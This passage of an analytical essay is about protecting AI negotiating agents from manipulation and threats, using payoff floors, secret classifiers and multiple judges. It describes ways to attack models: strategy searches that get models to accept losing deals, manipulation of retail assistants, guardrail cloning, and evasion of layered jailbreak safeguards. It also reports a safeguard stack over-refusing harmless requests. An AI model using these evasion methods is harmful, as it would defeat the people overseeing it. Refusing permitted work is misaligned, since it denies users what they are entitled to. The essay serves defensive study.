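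The experiment tested the strategies in a small market for coffee beans. The seller has ten beans that it values at $4 each. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 per bean benefits both, and a seller that accepts less than $4 would have done better not to sell. The buyer was always GPT-5 (version 5.1), which followed one of the strategies for up to five turns.

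When GPT-5 played both sides without any special strategy, neither side made a losing deal in 1,000 rounds. With the strategies, GPT-5 took a loss as the seller in 0.5% of interactions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 0.2%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%.

Many of the strategies would seem absurd to a person. They invoked invented treaties, imaginary emergencies or supposed technical limits on what the buyer could pay. One described the beans as hostages and the price as a ransom. By the baseline test, this is only an odd offer, because a seller who refuses keeps its beans. A classifier that reacted to words like "hostages" and "ransom" would wrongly flag it as a threat.

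Huang and colleagues suspect that strange strategies work because nothing similar appears in safety training. The sellers in their experiment held firm against well-known moves such as extreme opening demands and appeals to authority. Yet Wang and colleagues' attacker profited with many of the same moves. The models and games differ, but the search may also explain the contrast. An appeal to authority that has survived five rounds of selection against a particular target may succeed where a stock one fails, in which case familiarity with a tactic gives limited protection.

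### Why an average understates the risk

The low loss rate of 0.5% is an average over thousands of different strategies. Every strategy might work once in 200 attempts, or one strategy in 200 might work every time while the rest never do. Huang and colleagues report a single rate for each seller, which fits both possibilities.

The difference matters to a company whose agent negotiates 10,000 times. If every strategy has the same 0.5% chance of winning, the company can expect about 50 losing deals whatever its counterparties do. If one strategy in 200 always wins, counterparties that choose at random will also cause about 50 losses. But a counterparty that remembers its successes needs about 200 attempts to find a winning strategy, and can then use it in the other 9,800 negotiations.

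The truth is probably between these extremes, so a designer needs to know the best strategy's success rate as well as the average. The same applies to a threat classifier that misses 0.5% of a varied test set. If it misses the same few wordings every time, a threatener only has to find one of them.

The strategy that does best in a search may just have been lucky. Suppose each of 30,000 strategies had a 0.5% chance of success and a researcher tried each one 20 times. About 130 would succeed at least twice by luck, and would seem to work at least 10% of the time. The researcher would have to test the apparent winners again in new games. Wang and colleagues did this with their attacker, which played 20 new games after the search ended. Huang and colleagues did not report retesting their most successful strategies.

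### Results on newer models

Microsoft Research released *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), the follow-up it had announced, five days after publishing the coffee bean experiment. The benchmark tests agents that schedule meetings or buy products for a user. The agents were GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of their counterparties followed manipulative strategies that people had written, and others followed whimsical ones that a model had derived from Wikipedia.

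The main measure is the share of the available value that an agent secures for its user, from 0 to 1. In scheduling, manipulative counterparties lowered this score substantially for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the only one that often refused to deal with them. In the marketplace they made little difference, because buyers already secured almost no value with ordinary sellers, usually agreeing to a price close to the most their user would pay.

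Telling the agents to work hard for their user helped only somewhat. It raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in the marketplace, but barely changed GPT-4.1's. Microsoft Research did not publish the share of deals that ended in a loss, so these results can't be used to update the 0.5% figure. They also do not show how well one strategy works when a counterparty reuses it. The benchmark's documentation, Microsoft's *Generating data*, lists a "single" setting for assigning strategies to tasks. If this setting gives every task the same strategy, as its name suggests, other researchers could use it to test reuse.

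*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested later models in a different setting. A simulated customer tried to talk a retailer's AI assistant into something the store's policy forbids, such as sending a refund to the wrong place. The customer had a prepared story and a sequence of tactics, and it adapted to the assistant's replies. It succeeded in 28% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8, 34% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36% against GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same goals but no prepared story or tactics, the customer succeeded against these models in only 12% to 22% of cases.

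These rates overstate how often the customer got what it wanted, because they include cases where the assistant resisted but then failed to complete a permitted alternative. A longer search might succeed more often, since the customer adapted within a conversation but did not learn from one conversation to the next.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues also had the customer make an honest, unrelated request first. Failure rates then rose to 42% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 51% for the other two. Repeating the full policy just before the manipulative request did not help the two models they tried it on. A threatener might gain in the same way by completing a fair deal before making her demand. If the agent gave its classifier only the latest message, goodwill from the deal could not influence the label, but the classifier would lack the history it needs to judge the baseline.

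### The payoff floor

In the ultimatum and coffee bean games, the target could have identified every losing deal with a simple calculation, because each gave it less than its outside option, which it knew. A payoff floor is a rule that rejects any deal whose value to the agent, *u*, is less than the value of its outside option, *d*, however the messages are worded.

Economists call this condition individual rationality. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) states it for a simple sale, in which the buyer rejects any price above its reservation price and the seller rejects any price below its own. The floor would reject every share under 30 in the ultimatum game and every price under $4 in the coffee market. False deadlines, treaties and penalty notices would not change these decisions because they are not part of the calculation.

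The rule is reliable only if the model cannot override it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) writes it into the buyer's prompt as a hard rule, but a persuasive message can get a model to break its instructions. Training can make violations rare. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it reduced the share of negotiations in which a buyer exceeded its limit from 7.81% to 0.20% when the seller begged for a sale. But 0.20% is an average, and a seller that searched for better messages might raise it.

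Ordinary software can enforce the floor strictly by checking the terms before the deal takes effect. Even a recent model may need this check. In an experiment in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept deals that would lose it money, even though it knew its own costs or what the goods were worth to it. In one case, a buyer accepted a price of $55 and a safeguard blocked the trade, leaving both sides with zero.

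In the freight-pricing system described in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), a fixed formula sets prices without processing the other side's messages, and a language model only translates between messages and numbers. Persuasive wording therefore cannot influence the price, but the agent also cannot respond to a good argument. The formula performed about as well overall as a language model that set prices freely, though the freely pricing model did better against the most stubborn carriers.

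A correctly set floor turns away only deals that the agent should refuse anyway, whereas a false alarm from a classifier loses a deal worth having. Setting the floor correctly is harder when the value of a deal depends on uncertain events. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models negotiated supply contracts with no one trying to trick them, and still accepted terms that made them worse off 15.1% of the time. They did worst when future conditions were most unpredictable. Software enforcing a floor on such contracts would need a good forecast, and a counterparty could try to influence the forecast too.

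The floor also doesn't prevent deals that are poor but not losing. If an ultimatum target refuses everything under 30, an attacker can still search for messages that make it accept exactly 30. The attacker would then earn 40, about twice what it earned before any search. The low marketplace scores in SocialReasoning-Bench come from deals of this kind, which a floor would allow. A floor wouldn't help in the auction either, because a target tricked into bidding too little loses the item and ends with zero, which is its outside option.

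### Why a floor lets threats through

A real threat gets past the floor by making the outside option worse, and a more effective threat lowers the floor further. For example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob in return for not destroying his $10,000. If Bob believes her, refusing leaves him with nothing, so the floor falls to zero and a payment that leaves him $9,000 passes easily.

Bob could instead fix the floor at the baseline of $10,000. Paying would leave him below that, so the rule would reject it. In the notation of the first section, the rule would then compare the result of complying, *a*, with the baseline, *n*, rather than with the result of refusing, *b*. It would reject every pure threat, where *n* > *a* > *b*, but still let through a throffer, because the reward for complying puts *a* above *n*.

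But a fixed floor makes an agent reject offers it should accept when its outside option gets worse for reasons unrelated to a threat. Suppose a seller has a $50 offer from one buyer, so it sets its floor at $50 and rejects a counterparty's offer of $45. The first buyer then drops out, and the next best offer is $40. If the first buyer changed its mind, the seller should lower its floor and take the $45. If the counterparty had threatened to drive that buyer away unless the seller accepted $45, lowering the floor would mean giving in to the threat. The prices are the same in both cases, so the agent can't choose the right floor without knowing why its outside option fell. A threat classifier is meant to determine this.

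A floor can still reduce the classifier's work by rejecting misleading offers that would leave the agent worse off than walking away. That leaves the classifier mainly with messages about what happens after a refusal. The agent should estimate its outside option from its own records or another source that the counterparty cannot alter. Otherwise, a false claim that the other buyers have left would lower the floor as effectively as a threat. When a counterparty claims that refusing now has worse consequences, the agent can keep the old floor until it has checked whether the claim is true and whether the counterparty is responsible.

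## Secrecy: what a hidden lending rule shows

The attacker in Wang and colleagues' experiment could practice against the exact model it would later face. A company can remove that advantage by keeping its threat classifier secret. A counterparty without a copy then has to test its wording on the real agent, and every test is a real attempt that costs money and may bring a penalty.

Secrecy takes little effort and does not require a better classifier. But it hides the rule from honest counterparties too, who may word good offers badly, and it can hide that the agent refuses threats at all. Researchers have studied the effect on honest people mainly in lending, where companies hide their credit-scoring rules to stop applicants from gaming them.

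### What a copy is worth

In the running example, 1% of attempts pass. Each attempt costs $20, and each one caught brings a $100 penalty, so a threatener spends $11,900 on average to win a $10,000 concession.

Now suppose she can get a copy of the classifier for $500, including the cost of trying out messages on it. She tests threats on the copy until one passes, and only then sends it to the real agent. Only half of the messages that pass the copy also pass the real classifier, so she needs two real attempts on average, one of which fails. The two attempts cost $40 and the penalty for the failed one is $100, so her expected total cost is $640 and her expected profit is $9,360.

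A much worse copy would still be worth having. If a copy costs *K* and a share *q* of its messages transfer, the expected cost of success is

*K* + (*c* + (1 − *q*)*L*)/*q*

With a $500 copy, this cost stays below $10,000 as long as *q* is above 1.25%. That threshold is so low partly because the search without a copy was already close to breaking even. If half the messages transfer, the threatener can pay up to $9,860 for the copy and still profit. The protection therefore depends almost entirely on how hard it is to get a copy.

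Counterparties can sometimes learn how a secret classifier works easily. If the classifier is only a prompt given to a commercial language model, anyone can rent the same model and guess at the prompt. An employee may also leak the details, and a counterparty can reconstruct the classifier from its answers.

### Learning a hidden classifier from its answers

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many questions an adversary must ask to get past a simple spam filter, which adds up a weight for each word and blocks a message whose total is too high. The adversary starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. If she turns one into the other a word at a time, the verdict must change at some point, and the filter must give weight to the word that changes it. She can then run more tests near that point to find which other words matter. She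 needs to learn only enough of the filter to find a message that passes and still makes her sales pitch.

Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and how many words the adversary considered. More than half the searches found a message that needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible one. These figures exclude runs in which the adversary never found a word that changed the verdict, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other.

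At $20 each, 9,000 queries to a bargaining agent would cost $180,000 before penalties, so nobody would send them to win a single $10,000 concession. At one cent each, they would cost only $90. Lowd and Meek's adversary keeps the cost down by sending messages to her own test account behind the same filter. A threatener could subscribe to the same bargaining agent as her target and test threats on her own account. A classifier that a vendor sells to many customers is therefore much harder to keep secret than one a company builds for its own use.

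Language-model filters are more complicated than a list of word weights, but copying them can be cheap too. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model to imitate the filters, or guardrails, that control what ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 may say, using only the systems' responses. The copies matched more than 92% of the originals' rules and cost less than $85 in usage fees, not counting the hardware for training. If copying the filter in the running example cost $85 instead of $500, the threatener's expected cost would fall from $640 to $225.

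However, a high match does not guarantee a high transfer rate. The threatener is looking for the rare threats that the real classifier misses, and a copy that agrees with it on 92% of ordinary cases could still make different mistakes. Few of the messages that fool the copy would then fool the original. But she needs a transfer rate of only 1.25%, so a defender should not count on the mistakes being different enough to stop her.

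Companies have copied language models on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. They mostly wanted Claude's skills in areas such as coding, but one of them, DeepSeek, also had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Collecting those grades is close to copying a classifier, since a grade is a judgment about a text.

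The episode also suggests that penalties can be weak. When Anthropic banned an account, the resellers who supplied access replaced it, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If a banned counterparty can return under a new name, the penalty *L* is little more than the price of the name. Commercial negotiators usually have a company and a history of contracts, which are harder to replace than an online account.

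Defenders can try to make copying harder. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against six ways of copying a language model, usually with 1,000 queries. Some defenses look for suspicious queries. Others alter the model's responses so that a copy learns less from them, or so that the owner can later recognize a copy. How well a defense worked depended on the copying method. Altering responses would suit a threat classifier poorly, because a plain acceptance or refusal leaves little to alter and a threatener has no reason to let anyone inspect her copy. Watching for suspicious queries is more promising, but the company would have to compare messages across all its negotiations.

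### A game in which the lender moves first

Strategic classification studies classifiers whose subjects change their behavior to get a better label. In the standard model, which Hardt and colleagues published in 2016, the classifier's owner moves first. For example, a bank commits to a rule *f* that approves or denies loan applications. Each applicant sees the rule and can then change her application in ways, such as opening extra credit cards, that improve her score without making her more likely to repay.

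Approval is worth 1 to the applicant and denial −1, so she will pay up to 2 to turn a denial into an approval. She makes the cheapest change that gets her approved, or does nothing if that change would cost more than 2. The bank takes this into account when it chooses its lending rule.

Suppose applicants with a true credit score of 50 or more will repay, and that raising a score by up to 10 points is worth the trouble. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 50, everyone with a true score of 40 or more gets a loan. If it publishes a cutoff of 60, loans go to exactly those who will repay, but applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 have to go to the trouble of raising them.

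Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens if the bank uses such a rule but keeps it secret. Applicants then look at other people's applications and outcomes and form an estimate of the rule, written *f̂*. They change their applications to satisfy the estimate, while the bank still judges them by *f*. The price of opacity is the increase in the bank's error rate:

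price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

If the bank's error rate is higher when applicants respond to their estimate of the lending rule than when they respond to the real rule, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

One might expect a small error in the estimate to do little damage. In the example, suppose applicants are off by two points:

| What applicants believe the cutoff is | Qualified applicants who miss out |
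|---|---|
| 60 (correct) | None |
| 58 | True scores from 50 up to 60 |
| 62 | True scores from 50 up to 52 |

When applicants believe the cutoff is 58 instead of 60, those below 58 who can reach it raise their scores to exactly 58 and miss the real cutoff. Applicants at 58 or 59 think they already qualify and do nothing. The real and estimated rules disagree only about scores from 58 up to 60, which Ghalme and colleagues call the disagreement set. But the mistake changes the outcome for everyone with a true score from 50 up to 60, which they call the enlargement set. If 1% of applicants have each score, the two rules disagree about 2% of applicants, but the bank's error rate rises by 10 percentage points.

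Overestimating the cutoff does less harm here. Applicants who aim for 62 and can reach it exceed the real cutoff, and only those scoring from 50 up to 52 give up because they think they can't reach it. Applicants who are unsure of the rule can therefore protect themselves by aiming high, though this takes some extra effort.

### Secrecy turns approvals into denials

Everyone in the enlargement set would get a loan under the published rule but not under the hidden one. No applicant is approved only under the hidden rule, because an applicant who knows the rule makes any worthwhile change that would get her approved. Secrecy in this model therefore never causes a wrong approval. It prevents some wrong approvals and causes some wrong denials, and the price of opacity is the number of wrong denials caused minus the number of wrong approvals prevented.

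Publishing the rule is better when the enlargement set contains a share of applicants greater than 2 err(*f*, *f*). Secrecy can prevent only the wrong approvals that the published rule would have caused, and these make up at most err(*f*, *f*) of applicants. More than half of the people in the enlargement set must therefore be qualified, so the price is positive.

Ghalme and colleagues also built an artificial population in which the bank did better by hiding the rule, no matter how many examples the applicants saw.

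A threat classifier is like the bank's rule if we treat the label "offer" as approval. A wrong approval is then a miss, and a wrong denial is a false alarm. The price of opacity weights both errors equally, but a bargaining agent's owner may fear a miss much more than a lost deal. Secrecy could be worthwhile for that owner even when the price of opacity is positive.

### The experiment with loan data

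Ghalme and colleagues measured the effect of secrecy on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend money to one another. They used six features of each request, such as the applicant's available credit and the length of her credit history. A request counted as qualified if Prosper had given it a credit grade of B or better, so the experiment measured agreement with Prosper's grades, not repayment. The researchers simulated the gaming by calculating how each applicant would change her features to get a loan.

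When applicants knew the rule, the classifier designed for strategic behavior was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier that nobody games (84%). When each applicant had to estimate the rule from a handful of examples, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower. With 4,096 examples each, it was still about 4 points lower, and many applicants moved in the right direction but stopped just short of the cutoff.

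Applicants with few examples suffered most. The hidden rule denied loans to roughly half of the qualified people who would have received one under the published rule. About half of all requests came from qualified people, so these denials alone would add about 20 points of error. Total error rose by only about 9 points, so secrecy probably also prevented many wrong approvals. A lender that considered wrong approvals twice as bad as wrong denials might have preferred to keep the rule hidden.

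The researchers also used Prosper's social network to see what individual applicants would have learned from friends and friends of friends. One woman would have received a loan if she had left her application unchanged. All but one of her contacts had been turned down, so she formed a badly distorted idea of the rule, changed her application to fit it, and lost the loan.

These applicants respond to their best guess of the rule and leave no margin for error, which probably makes secrecy look more harmful than it would with more cautious people. Ghalme and colleagues also show that the bank can solve this problem if it knows how applicants will guess, because it can then design its rule for those guesses. When the bank hides the rule, it no longer knows how people will respond to it. A company could recover some of this knowledge by asking honest counterparties to write offers without seeing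 the rule, then checking how many of those offers the classifier flags.

### When the rule keeps changing

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) found that secrecy can backfire even when a company updates its classifier often, so that whatever people learn about it soon goes out of date. In the paper's model, people arrive one at a time, and the decision-maker can change the rule after each of them. The decision-maker is trying to find a rule that would make no mistakes if everyone knew it, and the model assumes that such a rule exists.

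The result depends on the assumption that people guess the current rule from past ones. They know every past rule, much as students may know previous years' admission cutoffs, and respond to a weighted average of them. The latest rule has weight 1, the one before it has weight *γ*, the one before that *γ*², and so on. The number *γ* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a longer memory.

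Hiding the rule can multiply the number of mistakes by two factors. One is 1/(1 − *γ*), roughly the number of rounds people's memories last, which is 10 when *γ* is 0.9. Even after the decision-maker finds the right rule, people keep responding to the old ones for about that many rounds, so the mistakes continue.

The other factor, *k*<sub>in</sub>, is the largest number of starting positions from which people could end up looking the same. If at most five kinds of applicants can present the same application, *k*<sub>in</sub> is 5. In the standard model with a published rule, someone who cannot qualify has no reason to change anything, so a rejected application shows the person's real features. Under a hidden rule, people may change their applications and still be rejected. When the decision-maker discovers that it wrongly rejected someone, it can't tell which of the five kinds of applicants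 that person was, so it learns less from the mistake.

Shao and colleagues constructed cases in which every method without randomness has an increase of at least about 1/(1 − *γ*), and others in which every such method has an increase of at least about *k*<sub>in</sub>. Their method keeps the increase to roughly the product of the two, or about 50 in these examples. These are worst cases, with people arriving in the least helpful order, so a typical company would do better. The assumption that people know all the past rules also fits university admissions better than a threat classifier that nobody outside the company has seen.

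### Honest counterparties learn more slowly

The lending results matter for threats because an honest counterparty may also have to adapt to a strict classifier. Suppose a supplier writes that it can't hold a delivery slot after Friday because another customer wants it. By the baseline test this is an offer, since the supplier would have sold the slot to the other customer anyway. But a classifier designed to catch disguised threats may flag any deadline that comes without evidence. A supplier that didn't know this might leave out the explanation to sound less pushy, when it should have attached the other customer's order, and so make a flag more likely, like the woman who hurt her own case by changing her loan application.

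In the first section's table, the agent receives 9,900 honest offers and 100 threats. If secrecy caused an additional 1% of honest counterparties to trigger an alarm, the agent would lose 99 more deals, while secrecy could stop at most 100 threats. When threats are rare, a hidden rule is therefore worth having only if it confuses very few honest counterparties.

Ghalme and colleagues let qualified and unqualified applicants learn from the same number of examples. In bargaining, a threatener who expects to win $10,000 has a reason to run thousands of tests, while a small supplier may write to the agent twice a year and will keep using wording that suited last year's classifier. A determined copier adapts much faster. While one of the three developers was copying an Anthropic model, Anthropic released a new one, and the developer redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.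 Frequent changes to the classifier could therefore confuse honest counterparties for longer than they delay dishonest ones.

People who have few examples of their own can also partly make up for this by sharing what they learn. In Germany, volunteers collected credit reports from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. Suppliers could pool their information in the same way, but threateners could too.

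### A secret refusal deters nobody

Lending offers no guide to another problem. A bank's rule works even if nobody knows about it, because the bank simply keeps its money. A policy of refusing threats can discourage them only if people know about it, just as a threat, in Schelling's account, cannot work on someone who has not heard it. (A surrogate goal has the same weakness.)

Consider again Alice's button, which destroys Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to her. She demands $1,000 and has bound herself to press the button if he refuses. She gains $1,000 if he gives in and loses $500 if he doesn't, so the threat is worth making if she thinks he will give in more than a third of the time. In general, a threatener who will carry out her threat needs the chance of success to be greater than

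*k*/(*D* + *k*)

where *D* is her demand and *k* is what carrying out the threat costs her.

Suppose Bob's agent refuses every threat it detects, and it detects 95% of them. If Alice knows this, she expects to succeed at most 5% of the time and to lose $425 on average, so she leaves Bob alone. If the policy is secret, she may guess that the agent will give in half the time and expect to gain $250. She makes the threat, the agent almost certainly refuses, and she presses the button. The classifier worked as Bob wanted, but Alice loses $500 and Bob loses everything.

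An applicant who misjudges a hidden lending rule loses a loan, and the bank loses a customer. When a threatener misjudges a hidden refusal policy, she may carry out her threat and harm the recipient because she bound herself to do so, wants others to take her next threat seriously, or is angry.

The same problem weakens the case for making every test a real attempt. The search in the running example costs $11,900, so a threatener who knows the odds won't start. But if she thinks 5% of attempts pass, when only 1% do, she expects to spend only $2,300. She may give up after a few dozen failures, but each of those was a real threat to the agent. If she kept going until she succeeded, the agent would refuse 99 threats on average. Even if she carried out only one refused threat in a hundred, and each did $10,000 of damage, the expected harm would be $9,900, nearly as much as the concession she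 wanted.

The agent faces a similar choice about whether to explain each refusal. If it says it is refusing because it considers the message a threat, the threatener learns that threats fail, and an honest counterparty can correct a misunderstanding. But anyone copying the classifier also learns what label the message received. An unexplained refusal reveals less, since the agent might simply have disliked the terms, but it also does little to discourage the next threat.

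### Publishing the policy and hiding the model

A company could publish its policy but keep the model, prompt, training examples and threshold secret. It would announce that its agent refuses threats, explain the baseline test, and say what evidence it wants from a counterparty whose message mentions a deadline or a loss. Honest counterparties would then know what to write, and threateners would know to expect a refusal, but neither could test messages in private.

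*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives some theoretical support for partial disclosure. In the paper's model, the owner of a classifier can truthfully announce a set of rules that includes the real one. For instance, a lender might say only that it ignores collateral. The right announcement can help qualified people pass without giving unqualified people enough information to do the same.

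In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only people with at least 1.9 are qualified. People gain 1 by passing and lose an amount equal to any increase they make in their score. If the classifier's owner publishes the rule, the best cutoff is 2. Everyone with a score of at least 1 then raises it to 2 and passes, so the classifier is right only 55% of the time.

Now suppose people know only that the cutoff is either 1.8 or 2, and think 1.8 is 90% likely. Going from 1.8 to 2 would cost them 0.2 and raise their chance of passing by only 0.1, so most people stop at 1.8 and fail. Only those who start at 1.9 or above think it's worth going to 2, and these are exactly the qualified people, so the classifier makes no mistakes.

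People in this example already believed the cutoff was one of these two numbers, so saying nothing would have worked just as well. The result also depends on their misjudging which number is more likely. Someone who could try repeatedly would soon notice that 1.8 never passes. The example is therefore a better argument for withholding a threshold from people who apply only once than from a threatener who can keep testing.

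Publishing the policy has its own risks. A threatener can give the text to a commercial language model, use that model as a rough copy of the real agent, and test wording on it without messaging the agent. Wording that misleads one language model may well mislead another, and even a transfer rate a little above 1% would make her search worthwhile. She can also learn from the text which lie to prepare, that she would have done the harmful thing anyway, though most threateners would think of that without help.

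Counterparties also have to believe the announcement, and even a company that often gives in would like people to think it never does. A record of past refusals would help, as would an outside auditor who tested the hidden classifier and published its miss rate. The auditor would have to search for threats that the classifier misses, not just test it on a fixed collection.

Even a credible announcement deters only threats that are expensive to carry out. If Alice's button cost her $20 instead of $500, she would threaten Bob whenever she saw more than a 2% chance of success, so a published miss rate of 5% would encourage her.

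## Several judges and randomly chosen judges

A threatener who has copied a secret classifier, or guessed how it works, needs to learn only one set of mistakes. A company can make this harder by having several judges read each message, or by picking one of them at random each time. Both arrangements depend on the judges making different mistakes.

### What a second judge adds

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of threats, and the agent refuses a message if either judge flags it, so each has a veto. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1% of threats. In general, if the judges miss shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

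*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

At a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1% plus half of 9%, or 5.5%.

A second judge raises a threatener's costs far more if its errors are independent of the first judge's. In the running example, each attempt costs $20 and each caught attempt costs a further $100, so getting past one judge that misses 10% of threats costs $1,100 on average. Adding an independent second judge raises that to $11,900, more than the $10,000 concession. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the cost rises only to about $2,080, which leaves an expected profit of about $7,900.

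Vetoes also add false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 2% of honest offers and the errors are independent, the two together flag almost 4%. With 100 threats among 10,000 messages, as in the first section's table, the second judge catches 9 more threats and turns away 194 more honest counterparties. If the judges' misses and false alarms each have a correlation of 0.5, those numbers fall to 4.5 and 97. Either way, the agent loses about 22 honest deals for each extra threat it catches. The second veto is therefore worth having only if a miss does more than about 22 times as much harm as a lost deal, or if threats are more common than 1%.

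A majority vote is gentler on honest counterparties. With independent errors, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Threats missed | Honest offers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 2% |
| Two judges, either may veto | 1% | 4% |
| Three judges, any may veto | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Three judges, majority decides | 2.8% | 0.1% |

The majority vote reduces both errors compared with a single judge. But a threatener has to fool only two of the three judges, and most of the improvement can disappear if the judges make the same mistakes.

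### One message is enough

These percentages are averages over a fixed collection of threats, so they don't measure whether an adaptive counterparty could find a wording that fools all the judges at once.

Suppose two judges each miss 1% of a test collection, and every miss is a threat written as a notice about somebody else's rules. A counterparty who discovers this will write all her threats that way, and nearly all of them may pass. If instead each judge misses 10% of threats but no wording fools both, she will never get a threat past the pair, even though either judge alone would be easy to fool. The designer therefore has to look for messages that fool both judges.

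### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured this overlap for safeguards against jailbreaks. Companies often stack such safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The researchers put seven around a language model:

- a filter that blocks improbable wording
- a simple statistic for unusual text
- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to recognize harmful requests and responses
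- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity at an early and a middle layer
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- an aggregator that runs several altered copies of the request and follows the majority of the responses

The protected model was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The researchers chose a weak model because they could not measure shared failures if the safeguards never failed. An automated attacker that knew which safeguard it faced tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, testing a median of 720 candidate prompts for each. The researchers ran every attack three times.

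The researchers first attacked each safeguard separately and found that the safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, mainly because some requests were easy to get answered whichever safeguard was in place. For the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack against the model with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair exceeded this by more than 0.03, which is well within the noise. About 71% of the correlation between safeguards disappeared once the researchers accounted for how easily the unprotected model answered each request.

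The researchers then gave all the safeguards the same 800 prompts from the attacks. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the statistic for unusual text blocked 7. The early-layer probe and the filter for improbable wording had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything. A test with fixed prompts would have made the filter and the middle-layer probe look useful, because the filter had blocked every prompt from an older, fixed attack and the probe had blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their original form.

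Finally, they attacked the assembled stack. Because the guard model did most of the work, they also tested the other six without it.

| Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best of the six without the guard model | 65% |
| All six without the guard model | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven | 2% |

If the six safeguards failed independently, multiplying their individual failure rates would give a success rate of only 14% for attempts, not 57%. None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than its stronger member alone.

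Alotaibi and Ahmed made a more careful prediction by counting only the requests that had got past each of the six safeguards in separate attacks. This gave 47%, still 10 points below the measured rate. They attribute the gap to interactions between the combined safeguards, but luck in the search probably explains part of it. Two attacks that each succeed 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only about 67% of requests. Combining the results of separate attacks can therefore make safeguards look useful when they do nothing. The prediction was also too low for the pair of text filters, which do not change the model's responses, at 65% compared with a measured 72%.

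The guard model's 3% also depended on the method of attack. In a second attack, a language model wrote the prompts and tested only about 24 candidates per request. This attack did worse against every other safeguard, as expected from such a short search, but it got past the guard model 19% of the time. A company that had tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated how well its best judge resisted attacks.

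The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, while the unprotected model refused 8 and the guard model alone refused 26. The requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals. The stack also refused 23 requests that no safeguard refused on its own, because some safeguards change what the model reads or writes. Judges that only label a message would not interact this way, so their combined false alarms could not exceed the sum of each judge's false alarms.

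The experiment used small, old models and tested harmful requests, not threats, so its percentages do not carry over to bargaining. The finding about easy requests probably does, because some threats are hard for every judge. Judges that see only Alice's message about negative ads cannot tell whether she would have run them anyway, so adding more of these judges will not help. Giving the judges different information is more promising. For example, one could read the negotiation history while another checks whether the ads would be worth their cost.

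### How often language models share mistakes

Companies will probably use language models as judges, and different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

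With only two labels, two judges that are both wrong always agree, so the useful measure is how often they are wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, which had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

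*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For nine judges it gives about 2.2. However many judges with this correlation a company adds, the number never exceeds 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The majority vote was 0.2 points more accurate than the best single model on one dataset, and 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two others. Better methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. The same is likely true of threats with a disputed baseline.

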